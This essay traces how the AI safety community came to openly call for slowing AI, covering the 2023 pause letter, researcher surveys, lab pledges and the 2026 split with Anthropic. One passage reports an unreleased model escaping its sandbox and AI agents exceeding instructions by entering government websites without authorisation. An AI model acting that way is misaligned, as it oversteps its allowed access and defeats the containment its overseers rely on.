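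In a tweet that peterhartree reposted on the EA Forum, Grace said people had "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand". A list that long could reflect either careful thought or people using the first objection that came to mind. At least one of the reasons seemed to be becoming less common. Grace listed the argument that advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers, but added in a note that she hadn't heard it recently and that views might have changed. Her only example was Beckstead's post from 2015.

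Strategic silence would also leave few documents, because an essay explaining why nobody should mention slowing AI would itself mention it. Some people clearly did keep quiet for tactical reasons. Yudkowsky admitted in 2022 that he had told others not to connect extinction with the AI labs, and in 2023 he said he had assumed that stopping AI had no popular support. One of lc's commenters suggested that people working on policy were partly planning to become the designated experts from whom governments accept drastic measures in a crisis, as they did with Covid lockdowns. Officials might trust them less in an emergency if they had already caused trouble with grassroots campaigns, though the commenter wasn't sure that this was why people had neglected such campaigns.

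Tactical silence also reflects a judgment, but one that is vulnerable to error because outsiders can't test it. If everyone who wants a slowdown stays quiet because they think support is low, they will all keep underestimating it.

### Motives people would not defend

Grace listed motives she considered less admirable than the arguments, or just sillier. Each had come up at least once in her conversations or seemed to her to be present.

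The most personal reason was the hope of living to see what AI might bring. If safe AI could give people very long and happy lives, a delay would be fine for later generations, but people alive now might die just before it arrived. Grace understood why someone who believed in that future would be tempted to aim for it, even if a slower course was better for humanity.

She also thought some people who loved what technology had done for humanity found it painful to look like Luddites, even superficially, while others wanted to join the intellectual adventure of building minds or disliked getting in the way of other people's projects. Some seemed to assume that slowing a technology would be unprecedented. She also suspected a more general bad habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that people called a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project.

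Other people's remarks support parts of this list. A commenter under her essay had argued in 2020 that nobody should build a technology that might end humanity until somebody had proved it safe. He found little support among rationalists and effective altruists, and attributed this mostly to the technological future they wanted. A reader of lc's post said openly that the present world was so terrible that stopping AI would remove all hope of a better one. Another wondered how many people were reluctant to see AI slow down because its progress kept proving them right. After spending hundreds of hours reading about AI risk without being able to change anything, this reader wanted the satisfaction of saying "I told you so".

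The hope of living to see AI's benefits was not entirely a secret motive, since Bostrom had discussed it in *Superintelligence* as an argument for speed. It is also a weaker reason for haste than it looks. For someone who cares only about surviving into the good future and thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, the drawback of waiting a year is the risk of dying from something else first. For a 40-year-old American that risk is roughly 0.2 per cent, so the delay is worth it if an extra year of research lowers the danger from AI by about 0.2 of a percentage point. A 70-year-old, with a yearly risk of around 2 per cent, would need a reduction of about 1.8 points.

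On Beckstead's assumption that twenty years of research would halve the risk, each year would remove 0.25 percentage points, enough to make waiting worthwhile for the 40-year-old but not for the 70-year-old. Most people in the AI safety community were well under 70. A selfish young member who thought safety research was fairly useful should have wanted to wait, but people with such hopes may never have done the calculation.

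Career interest is harder to assess, because nobody in these discussions admitted to it. It may have mattered for staff at AI companies and for people who wanted to join them. It can't explain why MIRI's researchers, who had no products to sell, didn't campaign for a slowdown. Habit may be a better explanation in their case. One EA Forum user pointed out that the name "AGI alignment community" already implies that alignment is the solution, and proposed naming the community after the risk.

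Explanations of this kind are easy to overuse. A commenter who had grown up among advocates of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, remembered them blaming their lack of success on other people's "deathism" or stupidity. The commenter thought the advocates had not examined their own motives and had done more to make cryonics look strange than to win anyone over. People who propose slowing AI can make the same mistake by deciding that their critics must be afraid or self-interested.

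### Weighing the testimony

The witnesses are a poor sample because they were people who read long posts about slowing AI and cared enough to comment. People who found the subject too uncomfortable to think about, or who had dismissed it years before and lost interest, were unlikely to join in. Nearly all the testimony also relies on memory. No one seems to have asked a representative group between 2015 and 2021 whether they felt free to advocate slower AI.

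The changes of mind in 2022 could be evidence of either a taboo or a considered judgment. Grace had the impression that people moved towards her views when she argued with them in person. If they had spent years working out their objections, a few conversations should not have been enough to change their minds. But AI also progressed rapidly that year and pessimism about alignment grew, so people could have had new reasons to reconsider. The commenter who had opposed a slowdown for years changed his mind for such reasons, which fits a considered judgment better than a taboo.

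The evidence suggests that people had some real arguments against advocating a slowdown, but were also mildly inhibited from doing so. The balance between the two seems to have varied across the community.

- At Open Philanthropy, considered judgment fits best, since Beckstead had published his reasoning. It was thin for such an important question, though, and there is little public sign that anyone revisited it as AI improved.

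- Some technical researchers had also decided for themselves. Rohin Shah of DeepMind could give reasons that applied to the world and another that applied only to him.

- Strategic silence fits Yudkowsky and others who worried about relations with the labs, and probably some of the people working on policy. Many of them expected to speak up later, or hoped to get restraint without a public campaign.

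- For staff at the AI companies, any of the four explanations could be right. They had the strongest personal reasons to be tactful, and they gave almost no testimony.

"Quasi-taboo" best describes what newcomers and ordinary forum readers experienced. They usually hadn't heard the private discussions and could find little writing that explained the decision. They could tell that respected people didn't advocate slowing AI, and some felt awkward asking why.

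## What happened when people began to call for a slowdown openly?

People in AI safety argued for silence partly because they predicted that calls for a slowdown would offend machine learning researchers and make the AI companies stop listening to the safety community. They also predicted that if they kept quiet, their allies inside the companies could hold development back when the danger came close. After 2022 some people called for a slowdown anyway, and what followed gives some evidence about each prediction.

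### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute made the first big public call for a slowdown in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, was among the first to sign the letter. Stuart Russell, who had argued against a ban in 2019, was also an early signatory, as were a few researchers at DeepMind. Elon Musk signed in the same month he set up his own AI company. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that he didn't sign because the letter asked for too little.

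For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. None of the people they spoke to was strongly confident that a pause was realistic, and one, a former technology executive, didn't believe that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Most of the people they spoke to didn't foresee the apocalypse that parts of it warned about, and worried more about things like misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power.

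The signatories of the letter signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act, and some wanted the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Everyone who replied agreed that AI was moving too fast.

The sample is small and includes only signatories who were willing to talk about it. Still, the interviews suggest that the debate of 2022, which was about whether a call for a slowdown could succeed, overlooked reasons for making one that would fail. These researchers thought the demand was hopeless, and sometimes badly argued, but signed because they wanted to change the conversation.

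AI ethics scholars published a reply attacking the letter within days. The institute had cited their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They objected that the institute was worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, and they also wanted regulation. So openly asking for slower AI was not enough to make allies of earlier critics of large models.

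Opponents of regulation were angrier. Yann LeCun of Meta joked about the Catholic Church calling for a six-month moratorium on the printing press, and Andrew Ng joined him in an online broadcast against the pause. Both were already skeptics, so the letter had not driven away a friend in either case. Ng had made his joke about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, and LeCun had dismissed fears of AI takeover for years. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". In 2025 his firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. People who had worried about a backlash had mostly expected it from offended researchers, and had paid less attention to investors who could spend money on elections. But such a group might have formed to fight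 ordinary regulation even if nobody had asked for a pause.

### Did researchers turn away?

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, about half a year after the letter. About 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to safety research, compared with 69 per cent in 2022. This suggests that the letter did not turn the profession against safety.

The survey also asked some of them, at last, which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. These figures include the 5 per cent who wanted progress to be much slower and the 16 per cent who wanted it much faster.

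Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the objection that careless rivals would pull ahead. Even so, more wanted faster progress than slower. So a safety researcher in 2018 was probably right to think that most of the field would dislike a call for slower AI. But about a third of the field preferred slower progress, which doesn't fit the idea that the profession would see any such call as an attack on its way of life. Nobody had asked the question before 2023, so the survey can't show whether the open campaign had won people over or put them off.

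Some famous researchers moved towards the campaign. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe.

By July 2026 many people inside the companies were willing to discuss a slowdown in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, along with Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. So did Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had helped to start EleutherAI, the group that lc once tried to talk out of publishing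 its research. In a personal comment Gao compared a coming explosion in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

This is the strongest evidence against the prediction that AI researchers would turn away, but the request was mild. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing was also fairly safe, at least at OpenAI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had helped shape the wording and that Sam Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. And the signatories were a minority of the industry, since Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by that November.

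OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. This is close to the old view that the time to slow down would come later, but now a leading company was stating it publicly.

Some people opposed even this much. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the critics wanted AI to advance fast, but that the pace they had in mind, though extraordinary by historical standards, was slower than the one the statement's supporters feared. If he is right, much of the disagreement was about forecasts. Someone who doesn't expect AI to start improving itself rapidly has little reason to build a way to slow it down if it does.

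### Did the labs shut safety people out?

Yudkowsky had avoided connecting extinction with the AI companies because he feared losing their goodwill. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three laboratories, all signed it. They were evidently willing to discuss extinction in public, at least in a statement that did not require them to do anything.

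AI companies didn't cut off contact with safety researchers either. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed the pause letter and stayed at DeepMind. Companies let outside groups and a new British government institute test some of their models before release.

Critics of a particular company had a harder time. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's haste unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. She later said that Altman tried to push her off the board because of it. She lost her seat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company also risked losing shares they had already earned.

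So the old fear was partly justified. Insiders could talk about the danger in general and stay welcome, but they could lose their position or a lot of money if they criticized their own company. That might explain why lab staff gave so little testimony in 2022. It also makes quiet influence look less valuable, because a person who loses a board seat for publishing mild criticism didn't have secure influence over the company.

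In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". It isn't clear that public campaigning caused this, since AI companies were also under growing commercial pressure.

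### Did the promised restraint arrive?

No laboratory paused in response to the March 2023 letter. That September, however, Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop developing its models if its safety measures did not keep up. The policy was firmer than Hassabis's remark about a "gray zone", and it applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did.

Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The company said the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Alexander had made the same argument about unilateral disarmament in 2022 on behalf of careful companies.

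In June Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause the development of new frontier models temporarily, or at least to slow it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Axios described Anthropic as the first leading laboratory to ask explicitly for such a mechanism. This call is consistent with its earlier announcement, since a company can refuse to stop alone and still be willing to stop with everyone else. In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of doom, that is the best strategy. But a promise to stop alone is most useful when no agreement exists, and Anthropic dropped its promise before any agreement had been reached.

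Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The company then halted the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months, as KQED noted in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During that pause, it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

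People who had trusted in restraint from inside the companies can fairly claim some credit for this. A leading company stopped its most important work without a treaty or a law, and listened to its staff about a release. Altman was also calling for an industry-wide slowdown. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, about a sixteenth of what the 2023 letter had asked for, and it followed a visible failure, whereas Hassabis had imagined stopping before one. By then more than a thousand lab employees had also publicly asked for a way to pace AI development, so the pauses don't show what private persuasion could have achieved alone.

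Eleven days is also too short to test whether restraint lets a careless competitor take the lead. The laboratories' leaders still thought it would. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits they felt unable to adopt alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week and said that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

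In 2022, people worried that a public call for a slowdown would embarrass these leaders. Four years later, the leaders were calling for one themselves, but said they weren't slowing down mainly because of their competitors.

### Old friends against Anthropic

By the end of 2026, the closest of the old alliances had openly broken down. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its pledges. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

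Many of the names come from the community this history is about. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, as did Roman Yampolskiy, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. So did Connor Leahy, another founder of EleutherAI. Alongside them were people whom the safety community had hardly ever worked with:

- Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of AI;
- Émile Torres, one of effective altruism's fiercest critics;
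- the head of the Authors Guild, which represents American writers;
- the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

This looks a lot like the coalition Alexander imagined in 2022, though Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are not among the names the organisers display. It also includes Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement to speed technology up. Constantin (2026) singled him out when reporting the statement in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Verdon could sign because the statement doesn't call for a slowdown. It rejects Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", and people can agree with that because they fear AI or because they dislike AI regulation. Such different people can oppose the same company, but they would find it much harder to agree on a limit to training.

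*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies. He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, and Coxon spoke to them. Anthropic answered that it had stayed true to its vision and was still trying to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

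Adler was one person describing what his acquaintances think, and many safety researchers still worked at Anthropic. But safety advocates turned against the company while it kept describing itself as their ally, which was the opposite of the break people had feared.

In May 2023 an essay written for an Open Philanthropy competition predicted that a moral backlash could make AI researchers outcasts and deprive AI companies of talent and money. Shaming did not stop Anthropic from growing, and the company raised more than $81 billion in its share sale.

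### How much of this was ChatGPT's doing?

Polls in the spring of 2023 suggested that Yudkowsky was wrong to assume there was no popular support for stopping AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause on some AI development and 25 per cent would oppose it.

It is hard to know whether he would have been wrong five years earlier. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022, and 52 per cent in August 2023. Between the last two polls, ChatGPT spread through offices and schools, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter. These polls cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of hearing scientists warn about AI.

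Advocates writing a letter in 2018, before GPT-3, would also have struggled to say which systems they wanted to stop. In 2023, the institute could define its pause by reference to GPT-4, a product that journalists and politicians could try for themselves. The good reception in 2023 is therefore better evidence about what people could have said in 2021 or 2022 than about what they could have said in 2015.

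People who had argued for waiting can claim that events proved them right, because the community had spent years building respect among AI researchers, and Bengio and many others were ready to sign when a good moment came. But few of the people who said "not yet" had a plan for recognising that moment.

### Second thoughts

The author of the July 2022 post on slowing AI, who later called many of the old objections "pretty dumb", didn't say which ones.

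The LessWrong reviewer who distrusted the popular arguments against AI guessed that Grace's essay had been very influential, since the reviewer and many others had changed their strategies around the time it came out. But ChatGPT had been released just before, so the reviewer's account doesn't establish which mattered more. The reviewer also wanted some credit for having hesitated at first. In much of the advocacy since then, people had seemed to care more about persuading others than about being right, and the reviewer feared it was too late for a sane discussion of the harm this had done.

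Nate Soares regretted the opposite. In "A case for courage", published on LessWrong in 2025, he urged people to say what they believed about the danger, loudly and often, even if they worked in policy. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an official who may take extinction seriously when someone states it plainly will treat it as embarrassing if the speaker does. His evidence came mostly from his own meetings and from the endorsements he and Yudkowsky had collected for a book calling for a worldwide halt. People who agree to meet the head of MIRI are probably more open to the idea than most. Even so, his account agrees with what Andrew Critch had been saying about Uber drivers and party guests.

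Ben Landau-Taylor, who had been on the edges of the same movement, thought the whole strategy had failed. In his 2025 essay for Palladium, he argued that the community had helped launch the companies it feared, through early investment in DeepMind and the grant to OpenAI. He also expected lobbying to backfire, because if activists convinced Washington that AI was the key to the future, the government would develop it for military purposes, as it had with other powerful technologies.

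One LessWrong reader answered that the fear of military use was nothing new, and was why the community had mostly stayed away from the government until two or three years before. This is a serious reason for silence, though hardly anyone had given it in the debates of 2022. Yudkowsky had, however, worried about a government project. Another reader wished people had not accepted this reasoning ten years earlier, because they might then have tried something that worked better.

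Events since then have given Landau-Taylor some support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were now seeking it. But there is little sign that warnings about extinction caused this, and the government has also begun to act as a gatekeeper for new models, which he did not expect. His view that there was no reason to think superintelligence was coming soon has held up less well, since 18 months later the leading companies thought they might be close to automating their own research.

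Other readers complained that he had misunderstood why people wanted more time. He wrote as though they were waiting for wiser governments, but most of the people one reader knew wanted time for technical research. Several admitted they doubted that even a century of research would be enough, and some of them now hoped to make humans more intelligent first.

The old position still has defenders. In a 2023 EA Forum debate about pausing AI, an OpenAI employee who also wanted slower development warned that campaigning might change the safety community for the worse. The employee argued that people excited by a technical problem tend to make progress on it, whereas activists can become so gloomy that they oppose useful research because it makes the danger look manageable. The employee compared such activists to environmentalists who reject nuclear power. A reader replied that the environmental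 movement had also moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Another asked the employee to mention in the post that they worked for OpenAI, and they did so within an hour.

In a more recent discussion, someone who builds more capable models at Anthropic defended the job by arguing that it lowers the overall risk of extinction. The same person saw around a 25 per cent chance that choosing this work was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful to the world.
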